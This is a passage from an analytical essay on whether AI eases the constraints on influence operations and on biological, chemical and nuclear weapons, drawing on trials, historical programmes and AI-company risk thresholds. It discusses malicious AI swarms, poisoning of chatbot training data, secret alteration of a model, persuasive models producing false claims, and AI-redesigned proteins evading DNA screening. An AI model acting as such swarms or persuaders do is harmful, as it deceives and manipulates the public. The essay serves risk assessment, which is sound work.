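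Some operations still seem to need many people. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing a Chinese police campaign to silence critics as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". OpenAI learned of the campaign when a user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. ChatGPT had refused to help the same user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. Operators with large staffs may be slow to replace them with AI, or may need people for work that AI cannot yet do.

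### Reaching real people

Investigators often rate an influence operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020. An operation breaks out when its content spreads beyond the community where the operators planted it to new ones.

| Category | How far the content has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no breakout |
| Two | Several platforms with no breakout, or one platform with breakout |
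| Three | Several platforms, with breakout on more than one |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

OpenAI gave the lowest rating to "Tech and Tariffs", its name for a group of accounts that amplified influence efforts from China and attacked the president of the Philippines. In May 2024, OpenAI had rated none of the first five operations it exposed above Category Two. These ratings mean that none of the six operations reached the mainstream media or broke out on several platforms. By the same definitions, DCWeekly's yacht story would belong in Category Five.

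Six ratings are a small and probably biased sample. An AI company can rate only the operations it discovers, and skilled operators may be harder to discover. A company that bans an operation early may also prevent it from finding an audience later. But other evidence also suggests that producing content is much easier than getting people to look at it. Meta called Russia's Doppelganger campaign the largest and most persistent Russian operation since 2017. In late 2023, however, Meta's analysts said that a set of the campaign's fake news outlets had not received "much amplification by authentic audiences", according to CyberScoop.

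Some operators go to unusual lengths to get attention. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* describes Operation Overload, whose operators email hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers examples of their own fakes and ask whether they are real. A published correction would at least show the fake to a real audience. Others try to reach an audience through someone else. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes invented Americans and Chinese immigrants who encouraged a real influencer to criticise the United States. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers Russian accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. By the workaround test, all of these operators lacked attention or credibility, and posting more would not have been enough to gain it.

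### What Russian posts did in 2016

Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen the Internet Research Agency's posts over two years. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined repeated surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users with records of the posts in their feeds to find out what exposure meant for individual users.

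In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media. Over eight months, 1 per cent of users received 70 per cent of the exposures to the Russian posts, and 10 per cent received 98 per cent. If exposure in the last month followed the same pattern, the other 90 per cent of users received one Russian post every 11 days on average. Ten times as many posts, spread in the same way, would have given them less than one a day.

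The posts also tended to reach people who already agreed with them. The operation favoured the Republican candidate, Donald Trump, and strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of its posts as Democrats or independents did. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in users' political views, polarisation or votes.

The study covers one platform and one election, and it can't rule out an effect too small to detect, which could matter in a very close vote. It also doesn't measure other effects the Agency may have had, such as making Americans distrust what they read online. But it is strong evidence that the Agency's output influenced its audience much less than the total exposure suggests.

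Researchers would need similar data to measure the effect of AI-run operations on the November 2026 US midterms. That may take a long time, since Eady and colleagues published their results more than six years after the election they studied.

### Conversations that change minds

The Agency mostly broadcast short posts, whereas AI can hold a separate conversation with every member of an audience. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how persuasive such conversations are on 76,977 British adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

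The average conversation with a model shifted opinion by 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

The most effective strategy was to give people a lot of facts and evidence, although the most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims. Tailoring the argument with personal information added less than one point, which counts against the common fear that AI propaganda will work by exploiting personal data. A small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as a leading commercial model of August 2024 when a second model chose the best of at least 12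 possible replies at each turn. This method doesn't require a large budget.

AI can also now outperform people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used 18,978 conversations across four experiments to compare AI with several groups of people, including debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Both groups could win cash prizes.

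| Persuader | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters, after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 points |
| AI without those limits | About 13.9 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It did no better than the coached debaters when it was slowed to a human pace. In a separate experiment, AI increased donations to a charity, relative to a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

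Skilled labour used to limit this kind of persuasion. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation, the typical length in the first experiment, would cost about £33, and a million would cost about £33 million. AI removes most of that expense, which could allow a small group to run a campaign that previously only a large organisation could afford.

When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, however, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If 1 per cent of a country's adults had one such conversation, average opinion among adults would shift by 0.13 points at first, and 0.02 points of that shift would remain 5 to 10 months later. For a full point to remain, more than half of them would need to have the conversation. An operator could have a larger effect with the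 same number of conversations by holding them in the last days before a vote, or by talking to the same people repeatedly.

The participants had also agreed to take part in paid surveys. In their 2025 paper, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe people's willingness to hold long political conversations outside a survey as a "critical bottleneck". Few people would spend 14 minutes arguing about housing policy with a stranger who messaged them. But the dating network with 4,700 invented characters shows that people will talk to an AI at length, and even pay to, if they think it is a person and enjoy the company. An operator could bring up politics in conversations that began for another reason, though nobody knows how well that would work.

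### Is attention the limit?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI misinformation were overblown because demand limits misinformation more than supply does. Far more false content already exists than anyone could read. Most people see little of it, and the minority who want it can easily find it. On this view, even if AI makes false content more plentiful and better written, that makes little difference to people who never see the content or already believe its claims.

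This argument fits well with the evidence from 2016 and with the point Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues make in their discussion, that the number of people who see a piece of content varies far more than its persuasiveness. In the formula H = min(L/a, M/b, …), attention takes the place of materials, so extra labour cannot increase the total once attention has run out.

Attention is a less rigid limit than the supply of a restricted chemical, though, because operators can compete for it. In 2016, Russian accounts supplied about 3 per cent of the posts that the average Twitter user received from Russian accounts, politicians and national news media combined. Posting ten times as much would have raised their share to 22 per cent if everyone else's output had stayed the same, but the share would have stayed at about 3 per cent if politicians and news media had also used AI to publish ten times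 as much.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that coordinated AI characters could do things that the Agency's staff could not. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in January 2026, describes "swarms" of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time, work towards a shared goal in different voices and adapt to people's reactions. A swarm could join many communities and make an opinion look popular in all of them. People often judge what is normal or true by what others around them seem to think, so a swarm could create some of the demand that Simon, Altay and Mercier say is missing. Its agents could also like one another's posts, which encourages platforms to show those posts to more people.

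Swarms could also try many more accounts and messages. In the data from 2016, 1 per cent of the Russian accounts produced 89 per cent of the Russian content in users' feeds, and by election day 75 to 80 per cent of exposures came from ordinary users who had shared the posts. Reach therefore depended on a few accounts that real people liked. If 1 in 100 accounts succeeds, an operator who expands from 1,000 accounts to 10,000 can expect 100 successes instead of 10. AI could also raise the success rate by testing thousands of variations and copying those that work. More routine labour could therefore attract more attention, at least until the successful accounts compete for the same readers.

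Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms recommend and moderate content. Large-scale coordination also leaves statistical traces, and a platform that finds one part of a swarm may be able to find the rest. For now, attention looks like the binding constraint on changing the views of a whole public. Swarms could plausibly change that, but the low ratings and the workarounds suggest that most known operators have not overcome this constraint.

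### Harm without a large audience

Attention matters much less if the aim is to silence somebody. Schroeder and colleagues warn that a swarm could send a journalist, politician or dissident constant abuse that appears to come from thousands of separate people. Only the target needs to read the messages, and may have to do so to check for genuine threats. The Agency would have needed many employees to do this to hundreds of people at once, so a shortage of routine labour probably did limit this kind of harassment.

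An operator can also try to influence what chatbots tell their users. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which has posted the same articles on hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and attract few human visitors. They think the network mainly targets the software that collects training text for language models. If the tactic works, chatbots could repeat the network's claims to people who would never visit its websites.

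Hundreds of millions of people talk to popular chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the companies that build these chatbots could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions their models will generate arguments for. A government that controlled such a company, or a group that secretly altered its model, would have the labour and attention that the Internet Research Agency had to pay for.

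## Biological and chemical weapons

Biological weapons use organisms that cause disease, or the toxins some of them produce. Chemical weapons use manufactured poisons such as nerve agents. Both require someone to handle living organisms or dangerous substances in a laboratory, and a chatbot can only advise that person. By contrast, AI can do most of the work in influence operations, which take place almost entirely on screens.

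International treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, and attacks are rare, partly because few people want to kill strangers in large numbers. Researchers can therefore study only a handful of historical programmes and recent trials. Most agree that skill has been scarce in biological weapons work, but they disagree about whether AI can supply it. Some argue that people can learn the essential skills only by working side by side with someone who has them. Others think a beginner mainly lacks someone to ask when an experiment fails.

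### The Soviet anthrax factory

The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Scientists at a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and extensive written protocols to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the factory's staff could not produce it at first. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, writes that production took five years. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the Russian institute came to work with them. Adapting the method to the factory's equipment, staff and surroundings then took three more years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. A Soviet smallpox weapon had similar problems when production moved to another site.

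The Stepnogorsk factory had funding, materials, trained staff and detailed instructions, but it lacked tacit knowledge until visiting scientists brought it. Tacit knowledge was a binding constraint, in the sense that output changed when its supply changed. The case is weaker evidence about terrorists, because Stepnogorsk had to make a reliable military weapon on an industrial scale, and a small group might settle for much less.

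Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, argues that the tacit knowledge a team shares largely disappears when the team splits up. An organisation's way of working can also help or hinder learning. Secret programmes tend to hinder it, because they keep people apart to avoid discovery. (Historians have made similar arguments about nuclear weapons.)

Kathleen Vogel makes a related argument in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). In 2002 American researchers announced that they had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, and many commentators took this as a sign that others could soon make worse pathogens the same way. Vogel interviewed the researchers and found that the work relied on hands-on skill their laboratory had developed over years.

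Designing or obtaining a dangerous organism is also only an early step in making a weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley lists seven stages between choosing an organism and having a usable weapon. Each needs different skills, and failure at any stage can ruin the work done before it. As Kremer's model implies, AI that perfected one stage would do little for a group weak at the others.

### Iraq's two programmes

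Iraq worked on biological weapons from the mid-1980s until the Gulf War of 1991. It had oil money, state laboratories, imported equipment and several scientists with foreign doctorates. It filled some bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, but specialists doubt they would have worked well. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames much of this on management. Leaders wanted quick results, and scientists who feared those leaders had little reason to report problems.

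Over roughly the same period, Iraq's chemical weapons killed thousands of Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians. The same dictatorship ran both programmes, so bad management alone cannot explain the difference. Chemical weapons production has more in common with ordinary industrial chemistry, for which Iraq could find engineers, and it doesn't require keeping organisms alive. Foreign companies also sold Iraq much of the equipment and raw material.

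### What money bought Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo is the best test case for what a well-funded terrorist group can do. In the early 1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan, assets commonly estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars, its own land and buildings, and followers with science degrees. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), their study of how the group tried to make weapons.

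| | Biological programme | Chemical programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lead scientist | Former graduate student who had studied viruses | Organic chemist with a master's degree |
| Attacks | Several attempts between 1990 and 1995 | Several, including Matsumoto in 1994 and the Tokyo subway in 1995 |
| Known deaths | None | More than 20 |

In 1993 the group released anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Later genetic analysis showed that the bacteria belonged to a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. Even an excellent microbiologist could not have killed anyone with that strain, so it is hard to blame the failure on skill alone, although a competent one would probably have noticed the problem. The lead scientist had trained on viruses but was working mainly with bacteria, and the group's hierarchy discouraged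 honest reports of failure.

A chemist in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. The group had the money to build a factory for it and bought the chemicals through front companies, but the factory had leaks and accidents and never worked as planned. After a newspaper reported in January 1995 that police had found chemical traces near the group's compound, the group destroyed much of its stock. In March, expecting a police raid, it hurriedly made an impure batch and released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

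Danzig and colleagues conclude that Aum's chemical programme was more capable than the Tokyo attack suggests, and that chemical weapons are probably easier for terrorists than biological ones. Aum could buy buildings, equipment and raw materials, but it lacked the judgement to recognise a useless organism and the experience to run a chemical plant. It also destroyed much of what it had made because it feared the police.

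An experienced outside adviser might have spotted some of these mistakes, and AI could plausibly give this kind of help. But somebody would have had to ask the right question and then tell the group's leader that the programme was failing.

Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist, had sent them alone. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence could not settle the matter by itself. If the FBI was right, one person with decades of experience and access to a dangerous strain carried out a deadly anthrax attack, which Aum had failed to do despite its money.

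### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Historical cases predate AI, so the best direct evidence of its effect comes from a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

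Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but no scientific protocols. They chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

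The main outcome, chosen in advance, was success at all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

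The main result is based on nine successes, and two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The uncertainty interval includes both AI reducing success by three quarters and AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the low rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

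There are signs of a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The typical-task estimate in the last row also favours AI, but the researchers chose to calculate it only after seeing the low success rates, and its interval includes the possibility of no effect. The result for regular attenders leaves out the people who gave up, so it loses some of the protection of randomisation.

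The models' errors and the participants' behaviour help to explain why AI did not help more. The AI group submitted its first orders sooner but was no more likely to order the right things, because the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and two fifths of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work.

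The trial was easier than a real attempt in some respects, because it left out getting materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested the tasks separately. But it used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than today's, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The result is good evidence that AI had not turned beginners into competent virologists by the summer of 2025, but weak evidence about whether this holds at the end of 2026.

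### Novices at a computer

A study of computer-based tasks gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience eight sets of biological problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. They got about 5 per cent right without AI and more than 17 per cent right with it.

The study describes this as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The success rate itself rose about 3.4-fold, from 5 to 17 per cent, which is still a large effect. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 5 per cent without AI and 28 per cent with it, while experts who could search the internet but not use AI scored 22 per cent. AI-assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. However, the experts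 had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices may have had longer.

AI helped much more in the computer study than in the laboratory, and the kind of task explains this better than the quality of the models, since both studies used models of the same generation. An AI system can answer a written question itself, and four fifths of the AI-assisted novices in the computer study reported getting direct answers to key questions. AI working alone often did better than novices using it. In the laboratory, a person still had to turn each answer into careful work by hand. The computer study also scored separate questions, so a rise from 5 to 17 per cent is a large gain, but someone who gets 17 per cent of a laboratory procedure right has no finished product.

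One part of the computer study gave a result closer to the laboratory trial's. In a virology design exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper containing the key method, and the AI group did no better than the others (53 against 58 per cent). In the study's other tasks, AI may have helped mostly by finding and explaining published knowledge. The comparison is flawed, though, because the instructions accidentally left out a required section and some models refused to help.

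About 90 per cent of AI users showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". Their evidence supports the claim about expertise, but an on-screen exercise can't test manual skill, and they say it is an open question whether the results transfer to the laboratory.

### Can AI make up for a novice's judgement?

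Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that novices cannot use AI advice safely because they don't know enough to recognise a mistake. Even correct instructions have to be adapted to the local water, equipment and supplies. Some trial evidence supports this view. Laboratory novices acted on wrong recommendations, and in the computer study, AI-assisted novices who said they were completely certain were right only about 45 per cent of the time.

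But judgement matters less as the advice improves. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and AI advice is right 90 per cent of the time at each. A novice who follows it blindly has about a 35 per cent chance of getting all ten right, while an expert who catches half of the errors has about a 60 per cent chance. If the advice is right 99 per cent of the time, the novice's chance rises to 90 per cent and the expert's to 95. In the computer study, novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Even with perfect instructions, someone must still do the physical work, so these figures are upper limits on what good advice alone can achieve.

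More than half of the laboratory novices without AI learned to grow cells, a skill that people traditionally pick up from a mentor. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that such work is hard for beginners. Video seems to have replaced some of the mentoring. An AI system that watches someone work and corrects them as they go might replace more of it, but the trial's participants had little help of that kind.

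The argument that novices mainly lacked troubleshooting help is therefore plausible for single, well-documented procedures, but much less convincing for a whole weapons programme. Stepnogorsk could already consult expert troubleshooters remotely and still needed them on site. Neither trial tested teams that had to fit several stages together in secret, or people with a few years of laboratory training. Those people may gain the most from such help, because they can already do the handwork and recognise many mistakes but lack specialised knowledge.

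### From test results to deaths per year

A company may know that its model helps people pass a laboratory test but not how much more likely an attack has become. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the research organisation GovAI, sets out a way to connect test results to the likelihood of an attack. (Righetti was also a senior author of the laboratory trial.) The analysis covers only the danger that a person or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic.

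Righetti multiplies six factors: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make such a virus, the share of those who would not be stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. The estimates come from past cases, comparisons with other rare events, forecasts and interviews.

The framework also defines in advance which test results would matter. AI would count as a "lab coach" if a randomised trial found that it enabled an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. It would count as an "ops coach" if an expert panel judged the attack plans it helped to produce satisfactory. The table shows how the estimates for these graduates would change if AI passed both thresholds and nobody took further precautions.

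| Factor | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 20 million | 20 million |
| Share able to make such a virus | 1% | 11% |
| Share of those able who try each year | 0.03 in a million | 0.06 in a million |
| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Attempts by capable graduates would rise 22-fold, because eleven times as many would be able to make one and twice as many of those would try. The total risk would rise only about sevenfold, because biologists with doctorates already account for much of the baseline risk and AI only doubles the share of them who are able. The annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If the higher risk persisted for a decade, the chance of at least one epidemic would be nearly 10 per cent.

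These numbers are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the annual chance with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave a median estimate of 0.6 per cent. Hardly anyone has tried to start an epidemic, so there is too little historical data to tell which figure is closer. As in the cyber risk models of Murray and colleagues, doubling any factor doubles the risk, so the binding constraint can't be identified from the formula. But only a tiny share of capable people are expected to try, which suggests that lack of skill is far from the only thing preventing these attacks.

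The laboratory trial is close to the kind of test Righetti proposes. Based on its counts, the true difference in success on the core tasks is probably between 10 percentage points worse with AI and 7 points better. Even the top of that range is below the 10-point gain that defines a lab coach, although the trial's tasks were probably easier than making influenza. Mid-2025 models therefore do not seem to have passed this threshold for beginners. A similar trial with current models would be much more useful for today's decisions.

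### Anthropic's weapons thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could functionally replace the rare expert talent that Anthropic calls "the limiting factor in developing novel weapons". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably object that a programme also needs people who can work together and combine the stages of the work.

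Anthropic's judgements changed little between June and September 2026. In June, it treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. However, it called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reached the same result for both thresholds. Opus 5.5 shared several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1 and that limited its ability to replace scarce experts.

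In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from tests in which teams used the model on two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

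The model evidently saves experts a lot of time, but no team's report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but overestimated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. Saving 13 days on a plan that won't work is of little use to a weapons programme, at least until someone with better judgement fixes the plan.

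Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand, and wants to know what score would have crossed the threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, notes the company's dependence on labour-intensive tests, which are slow to repeat for every new model. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Intermediate levels would fit the evidence better than a single threshold, because AI could remove most of the work from one stage while leaving the others unchanged.

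Anthropic already takes precautions below the higher threshold. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

The CB-1 judgement is compatible with the laboratory trial, in which AI barely helped. It covers models more than a year newer than those in the trial, and the company can treat a model as dangerous before anyone has proved that it is.

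### Scientists who asked for help

Known cases of worrying AI use involve trained people. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development (Vicens and Baptista, 2026, *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*). In one, the company blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could help vaccine development but also make the virus more dangerous (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons*).

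Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate, but Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the company's account before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). The public details don't establish that the users were state-sponsored weapons developers.

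None of these scientists used Anthropic's most powerful models. The company says its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer say the same of its current ones. Five cases from one company are a poor sample, especially as its filters may catch experts' requests more easily than beginners' vague ones. Still, the cases suggest that safeguards designed only to stop novices would miss the people best able to use the answers.

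### Controls on DNA and chemicals

Governments can also restrict materials. Many laboratories order custom-made DNA from specialist companies, which can screen each order by comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily, but a buyer can look for one that doesn't.

American rules issued in 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. A presidential order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace those rules, but they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening rules in December 2025, and in early 2026 two American senators introduced a bill to make screening compulsory for suppliers. Screening in the United States and the EU has therefore depended heavily on suppliers' goodwill while AI has been improving quickly.

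AI can weaken this control as well as the skill constraint. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past some screening software. Before publishing, they worked with suppliers on an update that caught most of these versions. Righetti counts help with evading screening as one of an ops coach's abilities.

Controls on chemicals are older and stronger. After Iraq used chemical weapons made partly from legally traded ingredients, a group of exporting countries began coordinating restrictions on such sales in 1985. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, adds declarations and international inspections. Governments can't ban many ingredients outright because they have ordinary industrial uses. But a group that tried to copy Aum's purchases today would face checks that hardly existed in the early 1990s,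 and it also couldn't get restricted chemicals from AI.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that export controls also increase the need for skill. A secret programme that can't buy a complete set of equipment has to combine parts from different sources, and may need more research to make them work together. Inspections can have a similar effect. Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo paused work, moved equipment or destroyed stocks when they feared discovery, and biological agents don't survive such disruption well. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that its members should create one.

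## Nuclear weapons and explosives

Nuclear weapons are easier than chemical weapons to control through their materials. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice that means plutonium or highly enriched uranium, neither of which can be mined in usable form, and producing either requires industrial facilities. Nuclear weapons are probably the strongest candidate for a serious harm limited by materials rather than skill.

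### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts worried about which "Nth" country would be next. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, set out to learn whether secrecy would hold such a country back. According to Nautilus, the laboratory wanted to see if "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from public information.

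The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American documents, has released the heavily censored record. Livermore chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could get help with computing but could use only unclassified information. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that a supervisor's facial expression couldn't reveal that they were on the right track.

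Livermore expected the work to take one year, but it took three. Dobson and Selden didn't know whether their design was any good until after their final briefing at the laboratory, when a veteran weapons designer told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima. The official conclusion was that a government with limited resources could design a credible weapon without stealing any secrets.

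That conclusion needs qualifying, because the three men were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and the designer who supervised them doubted that just any three could have done it. The Nuclear Museum notes that two experts who reviewed the design seem to have disputed some of the calculations, although censors have removed most of their critique. Nobody built the bomb, and the experiment assumed that the imaginary country had workshops, test equipment and a plant to make its fissile material.

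That assumption left out most of the cost. The design took about three person-years. According to estimates in the record, the plant would have cost around $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. Even at $100,000 per person-year, far more than young physicists earned in the 1960s, the design work would have cost half of one per cent as much as the plant. An AI system that did the design for free would have saved the imaginary country almost no money.

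### Why fissile material became the point of control

A fissile material plant is hard to hide. It needs large buildings and specialised equipment that few companies make, and inspectors can measure the material that enters and leaves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody has diverted material from civilian use. The system has had serious gaps. Iraq, a treaty member, ran a secret weapons programme throughout the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites.

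Dennis observes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, that most attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons target nuclear materials or the equipment used to produce those materials. For example, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet software sabotaged Iranian enrichment equipment.

For terrorists, this constraint is close to absolute. Hymans notes in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that most specialists think only states can produce fissile material, so a terrorist group would have to buy or steal it. The political scientist Graham Allison disagreed, relying partly on the novelist Tom Clancy's 1992 claim that a rich enough individual could build a thermonuclear weapon in five to ten years. No public record shows a private group producing even the fissile material since then.

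A group that did steal material would then be limited by skill. Long after the experiment, Selden thought that terrorists could build a weapon if they were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. AI help with design could matter a great deal to such a group, so the guards and locks at storage sites also limit how much harm AI could do.

### Countries that had the material early

It is less clear that material is the only constraint on states. Of the 17 countries that Hymans counts as having pursued the bomb, only India had separated fissile material ready when it began. It still took ten years, from 1964 to 1974, while successful projects launched before 1970 took about seven on average.

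Pakistan is a second test. Dennis cites press reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs. This help seems to have done little to speed up the Pakistani programme because, Dennis argues, the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build a weapon.

Both cases count against the simplest version of the materials argument, though neither is clear evidence. India's leaders wavered for years about whether they wanted a bomb. The Pakistani story depends on a few people's accounts, and Pakistan may have kept the Chinese uranium in reserve while it learned to make its own.

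### Can a country forget how to build the bomb?

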